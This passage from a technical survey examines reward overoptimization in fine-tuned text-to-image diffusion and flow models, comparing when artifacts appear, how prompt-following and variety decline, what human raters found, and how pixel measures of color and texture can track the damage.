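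Wang's team links the earlier collapse to HPS v2 giving nearly equal scores to images in the same group, since GRPO magnifies small gaps. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages the same typical size under both rewards. Closely bunched scores could still do more harm if noise or bias makes up more of each gap.

Shen and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with both families of methods. Reward backpropagation changed the images noticeably within 30 steps, while GRPO needed more than 100 steps for comparable results. These figures include changes of any kind, good or bad, so they are not onset times for artifacts, but they suggest that damage can arrive much sooner with backpropagation. The difference in computing time was larger still, with the ReFL run taking 16 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and the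 DanceGRPO run taking 480.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each reward but plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200, because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterward. The first oversaturated image may have appeared hundreds of steps before this general breakdown. The breakdown may also be a different kind of failure from oversaturation, since a collapse of all the metrics would point to unstable training. The researchers mention no such collapse for Grounding DINO, for ORM, or for HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

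Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO runs with and without the KL penalty but did not report the step at which quality began to fall. The penalty slows training early on, so the penalized run takes longer to reach the same reward. Comparing the runs at the same reward is fairer than comparing them at the same step, because the penalty would look more effective than it is if the penalized generator had simply changed less.

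Without the penalty, the damage at the end of training depended strongly on the reward. The DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 under the GenEval reward, but ended at 3.66 after training to render text correctly and at 4.16 after training on PickScore. *GRPO-Guard*, which modifies Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO to limit overoptimization, also describes reward hacking under PickScore as relatively minor.

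PickScore's artifacts may take longer to appear. But Liu's team suggests that the held-out metrics overlap with PickScore and could miss its faults. The PickScore run without the penalty lost variety, which those metrics don't measure.

The choice of images can also distort estimates of when an artifact first appears. To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained on images made in 10 denoising steps instead of 40. Even the base model produces color drift and blurred detail at 10 steps, so someone examining the training images could mistake these flaws for overoptimization. The team's pictures of training progress avoid this problem because they were made in 40 steps.

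### Why one step is not like another

How far a generator moves in one step depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which scales each update. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, Ba and colleagues used 0.00005, and the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO baselines in *GRPO-Guard* used 0.0003.

The similar step counts of 160 in Wang's run and 200 in Ba's are no evidence that the artifacts need a similar amount of training, because the learning rates differed. Adam, the optimizer in Ba's experiments, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If the other runs behaved similarly, a weight could move by about 0.0016 in the 160 steps before the collapse in Wang's run, and by 0.01, about six times as far, in the 200 steps before the first breakdown in Ba's. At the learning rate of the baselines in *GRPO-Guard*, a weight could move by 0.0016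 in five or six steps.

The size of the trainable adapter also affects how soon artifacts appear. A layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs has 9 million weights, but a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the rank used in Liu's experiments, trains only 192,000 numbers for that layer. A smaller adapter can change the layer in fewer ways. Adapters also have a scaling factor, so the same learning rate can change two generators by different amounts.

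In policy-gradient methods, the amount of randomness added to denoising also affects how fast the reward rises. Liu and colleagues found that the reward rose slowly at a noise level of 0.1 and faster at 0.7. Raising the level to 1.0 brought no further gain.

GRPO also has a clipping rule, meant to stop an update from making a sampled image much more or less likely. *GRPO-Guard* examines Flow-GRPO runs in which the limit on increases never took effect, while the limit on decreases often did at the last denoising step. So even when a paper publishes its clipping limit, readers can't tell from it how far an update moved the generator.

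### Counting images instead of steps

Counting scored images removes the effect of batch size. The total is the number of steps multiplied by the number of prompts per step and the number of images per prompt.

Wang and colleagues made 8 images per prompt and trained on 64 GPUs. They don't state how many images they scored per step in the main run, but in a timing test on 4 GPUs they scored 32 per step, or 8 per GPU. At the same rate, the main run would have scored 512 images per step and about 82,000 by step 160, though it may have divided the work differently.

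In the DDPO run on ImageReward by Black and colleagues, the aesthetic score for one of the four prompts began to drop within 25,000 images, or about 6,000 per prompt. Wang's run took more than three times as many images to go wrong (82,000), but far fewer per prompt, only about 16, because it used 5,000 prompts.

The more useful count probably depends on the artifact. A shift toward strong color can build up across all prompts at once, so the total number of images should matter most. A flaw tied to one subject, such as a misshapen wolf, should depend more on how often that subject appears in training.

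The other runs can't be converted to image counts. Liu and colleagues report 24 images per prompt but not the number of prompts per step, and neither Ba's nor Hong's team gives a batch size. Ba's steps took about 6 seconds each, so step 200 came after roughly 20 minutes of training and step 600 after about an hour, not counting repeated steps. Even with full image counts, backpropagation and policy gradients would be hard to compare, because backpropagation gets more information from each image.

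The table lists the available dates, including those from earlier papers. They refer to different events and shouldn't be read as a ranking.

| Study | Reward and training | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | ReFL, possibly at a very high learning rate | Overoptimized images | By step 14 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | LAION aesthetic predictor, backpropagation through all 50 denoising steps | The same image for every prompt | Within 2 epochs |
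| Black and colleagues | ImageReward, DDPO | Falling aesthetic score for one prompt | Within 25,000 images |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward backpropagation | Noticeable change of any kind | Within 30 steps |
| Shen and colleagues | GRPO | Noticeable change of any kind | After more than 100 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | HPS v2, Flow-GRPO | Severe oversaturation | Around step 160, or roughly 82,000 images |
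| Ba and colleagues | Four rewards, backpropagation | Oversaturation and stripes | Between steps 100 and 200 |
| Ba and colleagues | Three rewards after a rollback, backpropagation | Pixelated texture | Between steps 500 and 600 |
| Ba and colleagues | CLIP score, backpropagation | Falling HPS v2 and HP scores | Mostly after step 200 |
| Hong and colleagues | HPS, reinforcement learning | Collapse of the metrics | Shortly after step 1,200 |

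### Whether the order repeats

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the runs share a generator and most settings. In all three studies that allow such a comparison, HPS is the first reward to fail. Artifacts appeared earlier with HPS than with the CLIP score in Ba's run, and earlier than with UnifiedReward in Wang's runs. In Hong's runs, HPS was the only reward whose metrics reportedly collapsed.

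The three studies agree even though they used different generators and, between them, both families of training methods. But Ba's evidence comes from a single run with rollbacks, and all three teams were promoting a remedy for reward hacking. The comparisons also leave out PickScore, ImageReward, the LAION predictor and HPS v3, any of which might fail sooner.

This order compares rewards rather than artifacts. To find out whether color goes wrong before texture or shape, researchers would have to record when each artifact first appears in a single run on one reward. The closest case is Ba's first breakdown, but oversaturation and stripes appeared at the same check, so their order is unknown.

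No onset time is available for structural artifacts such as bent rackets or extra limbs. Hong and colleagues tracked their artifact detector's score throughout training but don't report when these errors first appeared. Because base models also make such errors, counting them at every checkpoint, with the same prompts and starting noise, would be more useful than recording when the first one appears.

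## Ignored prompts and loss of variety

Researchers can find some artifacts only by comparing an image with its prompt or with the generator's other images. For example, a generator may paint a frog well when the prompt was for a tiger, or it may give every person the same pretty face.

Reward training can make a generator follow prompts less closely in several ways. The reward may leave out the prompt or give it little weight relative to visual appeal. The generator may also converge on one style and use it even when the prompt asks for another.

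### Rewards that leave out the prompt

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt, and several early papers showed near-identical samples after training on it. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) added held-out scores that depend on the prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names for 250 epochs, scoring 512 images per epoch (128,000 in total), then generated 64 images per animal and scored them with HPS v2 and PickScore.

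The experiment compared DDPO, which had no KL penalty, with the team's own method, PRDP. PRDP pursues the usual penalized objective by a different route. The generator makes two images, a and b, for the same prompt, and training adjusts it until

log( p_θ(a) / p_base(a) ) − log( p_θ(b) / p_base(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

Here p is the probability of the denoising steps that led to an image. The appendix of *PRDP* gives the average scores:

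| Model | Penalty weight β | Aesthetic score (the reward) | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | No penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP | 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP | 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP | 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO produced similar images for all the animals, regardless of the prompt. PRDP with the weakest penalty did the same, which suggests that DDPO's algorithm did not cause the problem. With the penalty set to β = 10, PRDP's images still matched their prompts, and neither held-out score fell below the base model's.

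The penalty matters so much here because the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so only the pull toward the base model ties the images to their prompts. As β shrinks, the reward has more influence on training, and it is highest for the same few pictures whatever the prompt. However, the run with β = 10 also reached a much lower aesthetic score, so its images may have matched their prompts partly because the reward had been optimized less. A DDPO checkpoint with a score near 7.45 would have made a fairer comparison.

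Ignored prompts can also mean that training has failed. When Deng's team used DDPO to train a model on HPS v2 with more than 100,000 prompts, the model produced irrelevant images or even noise. Its HPS v2 score on training prompts fell from 0.2685 to 0.2464, whereas overoptimization would have raised it. DDPO normally compares each image's reward with the average for its prompt, but here each prompt came up only about five times, too few for a reliable average. Without these per-prompt averages, DDPO was unstable even on 45 prompts.

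### When appeal outweighs the prompt

HPS does take the prompt into account, but training on it can still make a generator worse at following prompts. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, for 300 steps each. They repeated both runs with the CLIP score added to the reward, and also tested their own method, D²-Align, which alters the prompt that the reward model receives. In the table, GenEval measures whether images show the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

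| Reward | Method | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.315 | 1.670 | 0.240 |
| HPS v2.1 | Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.283 | 1.703 | 0.239 |
| HPS v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.293 | 1.664 | 0.241 |
| HPS v2.1 | D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.323 | 1.771 | 0.246 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.317 | 1.744 | 0.239 |
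| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.286 | 1.520 | 0.236 |

Training the generator with Flow-GRPO on HPS v2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score by 22%. ImageReward and PickScore barely reflected this drop, and ImageReward rose, although both take the prompt as input. Preference models are therefore poor held-out metrics for prompt-following.

Adding the CLIP score to the reward restored most of Flow-GRPO's lost GenEval score. The new method, D²-Align, got exactly the same HPS v2.1 and GenEval scores as this simpler fix, without using the CLIP score. In DanceGRPO, adding the CLIP score raised GenEval but slightly lowered the CLIP score itself. The paper gives one result per setting, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

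A test on fixed images suggests that HPS v2.1 gives the prompt too little weight. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 photo captions and had a language model rewrite them to ask for features that people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting or lack of detail. For each caption, ten generators each made one image from the original and one from the rewrite. A large vision-language model judged which of the two images fit the rewritten caption better. The researchers then gave the scoring models the rewritten caption and checked which image scored higher.

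CLIP picked the image that better fit the prompt in 91% of pairs, PickScore in 85%, ImageReward in 76%, HPS v2.1 in 57% and HPS v3 in 38%. HPS v2.1 and PickScore both derive from CLIP, so the low figure for HPS v2.1 is probably not due to an inability to understand the prompts. The figures also imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so the test measures how readily a score favors an ugly image when the prompt asks for one and provides little evidence about ordinary prompts.

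PickScore's better result fits the training results in *GRPO-Guard*. A generator tuned on PickScore with Flow-GRPO scored 0.67 on GenEval, no lower than the usual scores of the paper's two base models (about 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.66 for FLUX.1-dev). A generator rewarded for correct lettering scored 0.52. So a strict reward for following the prompt can still do harm if it covers only one part of the prompt.

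Training on HPS v2.1 doesn't always hurt, either. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method raised GenEval accuracy from 63.3% to 67.4% with HPS v2.1 as the reward, and to 69.0% with PickScore. The figures are averages over three training runs, on 200 prompts with 16 images each. The paper, like Chen's, promotes a new method, but its result shows that the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome.

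Measurement problems could explain part of the disagreement. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports CLIP scores of 0.239 and 0.283 for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under two evaluation setups. That gap is larger than the drop from 0.315 to 0.283 in Chen's Flow-GRPO run. A tuned model can therefore seem to gain or lose prompt fit depending on how the researchers sampled from the base model.

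GenEval's object detector may also be more accurate on one generator's images than on another's. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single images from a model tuned on GenEval with the best of 16 from its base model. In one check, a detector similar to GenEval's estimated the tuned model's lead at almost twice what people found, because it missed more of the base model's correct images. If detectors are also less accurate on heavily stylized images, GenEval would exaggerate the harm from HPS training. Chen's team doesn't report a human check of its GenEval results.

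### How DivGenBench measures variety

Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for a generator's convergence on a narrow set of high-scoring faces, styles, layouts or tones. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, which has 800 prompts for each of these four properties. The prompts specify what should vary. One describes an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, and another describes a fire hydrant in the Rococo style. A low score can therefore mean that the generator ignored its prompts, not just that it lacks variety when a prompt leaves these properties open.

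For faces, the benchmark uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each face into 512 numbers. The Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of faces. Despite its name, a higher score means the faces are more alike.

Artistic Style Coverage measures a generator's range across 27 styles of painting. A style-recognition network matches each generated image to the closest painting in a collection of real ones. If the images keep matching the same few paintings, the generator has a narrow range. The benchmark uses the number of distinct matches to estimate how many of the paintings would be matched if the generator made unlimited images. It then divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings, so a score of 1 means the generator has as much range as that set.

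The Spatial Dispersion Index compares layouts for a single prompt, such as one for three boats on a white background. Grounding DINO draws a box around each object, and an algorithm pairs up the boxes in two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The index is then

1 − average of ( total overlap of paired boxes / number of objects in the fuller image )

If two images each show two boats, with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.2, their similarity is 0.8/2 = 0.4 and the dispersion is 0.6. If one image had a third boat by mistake, the similarity would fall to 0.8/3 and the dispersion would rise to 0.73. A generator that miscounts differently each time therefore scores higher on variety.

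For tone, the benchmark records each image's average saturation, average brightness and contrast. The Photographic Variance Score is the sum of the standard deviations of these three values across all images. The prompts contain 18 tonal keywords, such as "dimly lit".

None of the four measures tests whether an image has the property requested in its prompt. A generator that made bright pictures for "low key" prompts, which call for dark ones, and dark pictures for "high key" prompts would get the same tonal score as if it had got both right.

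### One look for every request

The next table gives the DivGenBench results. It includes SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues developed to limit reward hacking.

| Reward | Method | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| HPS v2.1 | Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
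| HPS v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| HPS v2.1 | SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| HPS v2.1 | D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | Flow-GRPO | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | DanceGRPO | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | SRPO | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | D²-Align | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

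A generator trained with Flow-GRPO on HPS v2.1 lost three quarters of the base model's style coverage and 59% of its tonal variance. One trained with DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPS score but lost only 27% and 37%. How much variety remains evidently depends on both the score and how the generator reaches it.

The sample images fit these numbers. Both methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. When prompts included "low key" or "black and white", both still produced images in their usual style. The generators also produced the wrong number of sandwiches and bears, and failed to render familiar characters such as Iron Man.

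With the CLIP score in the reward, faces became at least as varied as the base model's, and much of the tonal variance returned. Style coverage stayed below the base model's. It rose to 0.133 for Flow-GRPO but fell further for DanceGRPO, from 0.130 to 0.108.

Chen's team also showed 20 people sets of images from the base model and the four methods, and asked which model best reflected the requested variety. Random choice would give each model 20%. For tone, the base model got 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, the base model got 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. People evidently noticed the same loss of variety that the team had measured automatically.

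The benchmark comes from the team behind D²-Align, which got the best score in every column. The same team trained the competing models and took the Flow-GRPO settings from a run on PickScore, so a setup tuned for HPS v2.1 might have lost less variety. But at the same HPS score of 0.343, Flow-GRPO with the CLIP score had only about half of D²-Align's style coverage, so D²-Align's lead doesn't just reflect a lower reward.

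### Outside tests of published models

Guo and colleagues tested models published by other developers, to whom they declare no ties. One was a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO on HPS v2.1 and the CLIP score. Given prompts for unattractive features, this model produced images that matched the request no better than its images for the original captions in about 64% of cases.

Such a request lowered an image's HPS v3 score, used here as a rough gauge of conventional appeal, by 3.2 points for FLUX.1-dev but only 1.1 for the tuned version. The tuned model's images therefore stayed attractive even when it was prompted for the opposite.

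Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO did better. The base model dropped 5.2 points, the version trained on GenEval dropped 4.9, and the version trained on PickScore dropped 2.8. The PickScore version's images stayed more attractive, but it satisfied the requests about as often as the base model did. This is further evidence that PickScore interferes less with unusual requests than HPS v2.1 does, though the generators and training methods differ.

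The fixed look extends to facial expressions. Guo's team wrote 30 neutral prompts and made four versions of each, one for each emotion in the table. They then used BLIP to score how clearly the face showed the requested emotion.

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceGRPO version | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The tuned model became better at happy faces and worse at all the others, so it did not get worse at expressions in general. The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain because there were only 30 prompts per emotion, but the direction is the same for all three negative emotions.

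### Variety within a single prompt

A generator can follow every prompt and still draw nearly the same picture each time someone repeats one. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, tested this by making 100 images for each of 85 prompts, before and after tuning FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. One of their measures was the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. It is calculated from the similarities between all pairs:

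Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i · log λ_i )

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1. A hundred copies of one image score 1, a hundred completely different images score 100, and fifty copies each of two completely different images score 2.

| Model | PickScore | Vendi score, DINO features | Vendi score, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.226 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
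| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 | 2.02 |

Training on PickScore reduced variety, even though it seems not to harm prompt-following. The effective number of different images fell from about five to fewer than three, as measured with DINO, an image-recognition network. The model trained with a KL penalty made only about 40% of the unpenalized model's gain in PickScore but had about 65% of its loss in variety. This comparison covers a single penalty weight.

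Tan's team also found that policy entropy, a common measure of randomness in reinforcement learning, stayed constant while the images converged. The sampler adds a fixed amount of noise at each step, so entropy doesn't fall as the images become more alike. Researchers have to compare the images themselves, and the result depends on which measure they use. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), the LPIPS distance mainly reflects color and texture, while DreamSim also captures layout, pose and content. A generator that repeats one pose in many colors would look more varied under LPIPS than under DreamSim.

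*DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes similar convergence in faces, poses and even font colors in its experiments with PickScore and HPS v3. But that paper and Tan's both propose ways to restore variety, and those methods look more useful if the problem is severe.

Bhatnagar tested whether training leaves a generator unable to solve prompts it could solve before, using the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval with a small KL penalty. In 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model never got right and failed on only 3 that the base model solved. These counts don't measure how similar the correct images for one prompt are. They also don't show what a generator loses through HPS training, since GenEval doesn't reward beauty and so is less likely to push the model toward one look.

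## What human raters and automatic image measures find

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers looking at their own sample images, or from networks that score those images. Shen and colleagues had people grade images from several tuned generators on a fixed scale. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 and tested it on 500 prompts, 125 from each of four groups, one of them for photographs. Three experts trained ten annotators, and five of them graded the images for each prompt.

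The annotators graded each image as excellent, good, pass or fail on realism, detail, fit with the prompt and aesthetic appeal. Under realism, they looked for deformed shapes, wrong lettering, oily surfaces or oversaturated colors, abnormal highlights along edges, and overly simple textures. Each problem lowered the grade by one level compared with the other images, and an obvious one meant a fail. The realism grade therefore covers many of the artifacts in this catalog, and a painting can also score well on it. An image was excellent overall only if it was excellent on every dimension.

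The table gives the percentage of excellent grades, along with two automatic scores. DRaFT-LV is a variant of DRaFT. Direct-Align and SRPO are Shen's methods. Direct-Align lets training reach the early denoising steps, and SRPO adds a reward equal to the score for a wanted description minus the score for an unwanted one, such as a computer rendering.

| Generator | Realism | Aesthetic appeal | Overall | HPS v2.1 | DeQA |
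|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.289 | 4.292 |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 0.298 | 4.299 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0.296 | 4.236 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.297 | 4.353 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.294 | 4.373 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.289 | 4.275 |

ReFL and DanceGRPO received about a third fewer excellent grades for realism than the base model, while DRaFT-LV received no fewer. The overall share of excellent grades fell for all three, but the drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough that it could be due to chance. ReFL's drop in realism is about four standard errors if all 2,500 grades per generator are independent, but less than two if the five grades for each image count as one. The correct figure is probably in between, so the decline is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

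The three generators ended with almost the same HPS v2.1 score, so their scores don't explain why DRaFT-LV kept its realism. Shen's team wrote its own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and the choice of settings may have affected the results. The paper says reward hacking causes the poor realism of methods that directly optimize the reward, but DRaFT-LV is an exception.

The percentages also count only excellent grades, so they don't change when an image drops from good to fail, and a share of 8.2% can't fall very far. Because annotators graded images relative to one another, the realistic SRPO images may have lowered the grades of all the others. This would affect the base model and the other methods alike, so comparing them is still fair, but 8.2% isn't an absolute measure of how realistic FLUX.1-dev's images are.

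### Why an automatic quality score can rise as realism falls

The three generators with the highest scores on DeQA, the image-quality network, had the lowest shares of images that human raters judged excellent for realism. DanceGRPO had the lowest share, yet it scored higher than the base model on DeQA. SRPO's share was almost five times the base model's, but its DeQA score was lower.

DeQA does respond to some kinds of damage. It fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. A likely explanation is that blur, noise and broken textures lower the score, whereas gloss and crisp edges resemble the properties of a clean photograph. A stable or rising DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that training on HPS v2.1 has done no harm.

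HPS v2.1 tracked realism no better, since it gave SRPO and the base model the same score. However, Shen and colleagues designed SRPO to reward realism and organized the grading themselves, so an independent study might find a smaller gain.

### People's choices between two images

In the *GRPO-Guard* experiments, people compared 100 pairs of images from generators trained on GenEval and on correct lettering. Each pair had one image from standard Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO and one from the paper's modified version. People clearly preferred the modified version for image quality and overall quality, but *GRPO-Guard* does not claim a clear preference for fit with the prompt.

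For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two versions had nearly the same reward, 0.94 and 0.95 on GenEval and 0.94 and 0.93 on lettering. A high reward therefore did not require the standard version's poorer quality. The pairs did not include the base model, so they don't show whether either version was worse than before training. An automatic composite of HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward suggests that both were worse after GenEval training, with scores of 0.84 for the standard version and 0.89 for the modified one, relative to 1 for the base model.

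The human comparison also left out PickScore, the only reward in these experiments trained on human preferences. Standard Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore had a composite score of 1.16, well above the base model's. Yet *GRPO-Guard* shows that this generator produced distorted bodies, and nearly identical faces from different random seeds. A human comparison would have been most useful here, because the automatic scores don't reflect these defects.

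In a 2026 study by Ba and colleagues, ten annotators compared the team's multi-reward method with several alternatives, using 300 prompts. The method beat the untuned base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76.34% of comparisons, the model trained on HPS v2 in 74.19% and the model trained on HP in 61.29%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how the other models compare with each other. The method's odds of winning were 3.23 to 1 against the base model and 2.87 to 1 against the HPS v2 model. If preferences are consistent across opponents, the HPS v2 model's odds of beating the base model are 3.23/2.87, or about 1.1 to 1, a win rate of 53%. The same calculation gives the HP model a 67% win rate, close to the 71% that the group measured directly for a similar generator in 2025.

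People apparently liked the best checkpoint from HPS v2 training about as much as the base model, even though the checkpoint scored higher on HPS v2 for 88% of prompts. The estimate is imprecise. Every win rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/93 (71/93, for example), so each may rest on only 93 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

Raters seem to like the results of training on PickScore better. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) imitated a PickScore-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by adding a small set of fixed vectors to the base model's internal activations. In a test with 50 prompts, 25 raters preferred the imitation to the base model in 64% of comparisons and to the tuned model in 51%, so the tuned model would probably beat the base model too.

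Such choices are consistent with Shen's results, because a person can prefer the prettier of two pictures and still find it less realistic. The WISE ratings of Hong's larger generator showed the same split between beauty and realism after HPS training.

### Measuring color and exposure

Simple pixel calculations can show whether an image's color or brightness changed, whereas human grades don't show which property changed. In the formulas below, R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 1.

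Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, measured mean saturation, which is the average over all pixels of

S = ( max(R, G, B) − min(R, G, B) ) / max(R, G, B)

Saturation is 0 for a gray pixel and, by convention, for a black one. It is 1 for a pixel with at least one color channel at zero and another above zero.

They also measured root-mean-square contrast, the standard deviation of the gray values. *ReGain* (2026), which uses the same two measures to study damage from strong guidance, computes gray values with a standard formula that gives green the most weight:

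Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

contrast = √( average of (Y − mean Y)² )

The share of clipped highlights measures burned-out areas:

clipped share = (number of pixels with R, G and B all at least t) / (number of pixels)

The result depends on the threshold t (0.98, for example), so a study should state t and use the same value for every generator.

Colorfulness, a measure by Hasler and Süsstrunk, depends on how far the colors are from gray and how much they vary. *ColorNet* (2019) gives the formula as

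rg = R − G,  yb = (R + G)/2 − B

colorfulness = √( σ_rg² + σ_yb² ) + 0.3 · √( μ_rg² + μ_yb² )

where σ is the standard deviation over the pixels and μ is the mean. In *ColorNet*'s tests, it had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of colorfulness.

As an example, take an invented picture of four pixels, before and after heavy reward training.

| Pixel | Before (R, G, B) | Saturation | After (R, G, B) | Saturation |
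|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Grass | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Skin | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Cloud | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 |

For the sky, the saturation before training is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8, or 0.375. The average over the four pixels rises from 0.31 to 0.59.

Before training, the four pixels have rg values of −0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, and yb values of −0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The variances are 0.022 and 0.034, and the square root of their sum is 0.237. The means are close to zero and add only 0.014, so the colorfulness is 0.25. Colorfulness rises to 0.59 after training. Contrast rises from 0.15 to 0.22, and the clipped share rises from 0 to 25% because the cloud has turned pure white.

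These measures can disagree. A picture that is pure red throughout has the highest possible saturation, but because its colors don't vary, its colorfulness is only 0.3 · √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.34, lower than the example's 0.59.

### Measuring texture, halos and stripes

The variance of the Laplacian measures how abruptly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For a pixel with gray value Y, the Laplacian is

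L = Y_left + Y_right + Y_above + Y_below − 4Y

and the measure is the variance of L over the image. On a plain gray wall, L is 0 everywhere. With vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, a bright pixel has two dark neighbors and two bright ones, so L is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2.4, or −0.4. For a dark pixel it is 0.4, and the variance is 0.16.

Stripes, noise and bright outlines raise this number, as do real pores and hairs, while waxy skin lowers it. A generator that smoothed away skin texture and put halos around its figures could therefore get the same value as before, so the measure works best on a chosen area, such as a cheek or a stretch of sky. *ReGain* measures artifacts only within the subject's area and uses the same area for every method it compares.

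The frequency spectrum can separate some of these cases. A Fourier transform expresses the image as a sum of waves, and the power P(f) gives the strength of the waves with frequency f. The share of fine detail is

high-frequency share = (sum of P(f) for f above a cutoff) / (sum of P(f) for all f except 0)

*ReGain* sets the cutoff at a quarter of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, so the share covers patterns that repeat more often than every eight pixels. It leaves out frequency 0, the average brightness, which would otherwise dominate the total and make the share change with brightness and contrast.

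Regular stripes produce a narrow peak in an image's frequency spectrum, while noise spreads its power over many frequencies. In an image 512 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels make 64 cycles, so the peak is at 64. A spectrum could therefore confirm the stripes that Ba and colleagues describe under HPS v2, or the horizontal and vertical stripes that *GRPO-Guard* shows after DanceGRPO training, but neither paper reports one.

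### Few pixel measurements of tuned generators

Hardly any studies have applied automatic measures such as saturation, brightness and contrast to images from reward-tuned generators. DivGenBench measures how much these three properties vary between images, not how high they are.

Meral and colleagues measured color energy, the summed variance of an image's color components. Training on PickScore with a KL penalty reduced it to 0.55 times the base model's value, and training without the penalty also reduced it. This goes against the common picture of overoptimized images as garish. Low color energy doesn't necessarily mean pale images, though, since a single strong tint across the whole picture would also reduce the variance.

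Meral's team then tested whether color explained the gain in PickScore. They fitted a color and tone adjustment that gave the base model's images the tuned model's colors without changing their content. This recovered only 8% of the gain. Training on a reward can evidently change the palette a great deal even when the palette change alone raises the score only a little. The result also makes it less likely that any particular tint greatly increases PickScore.

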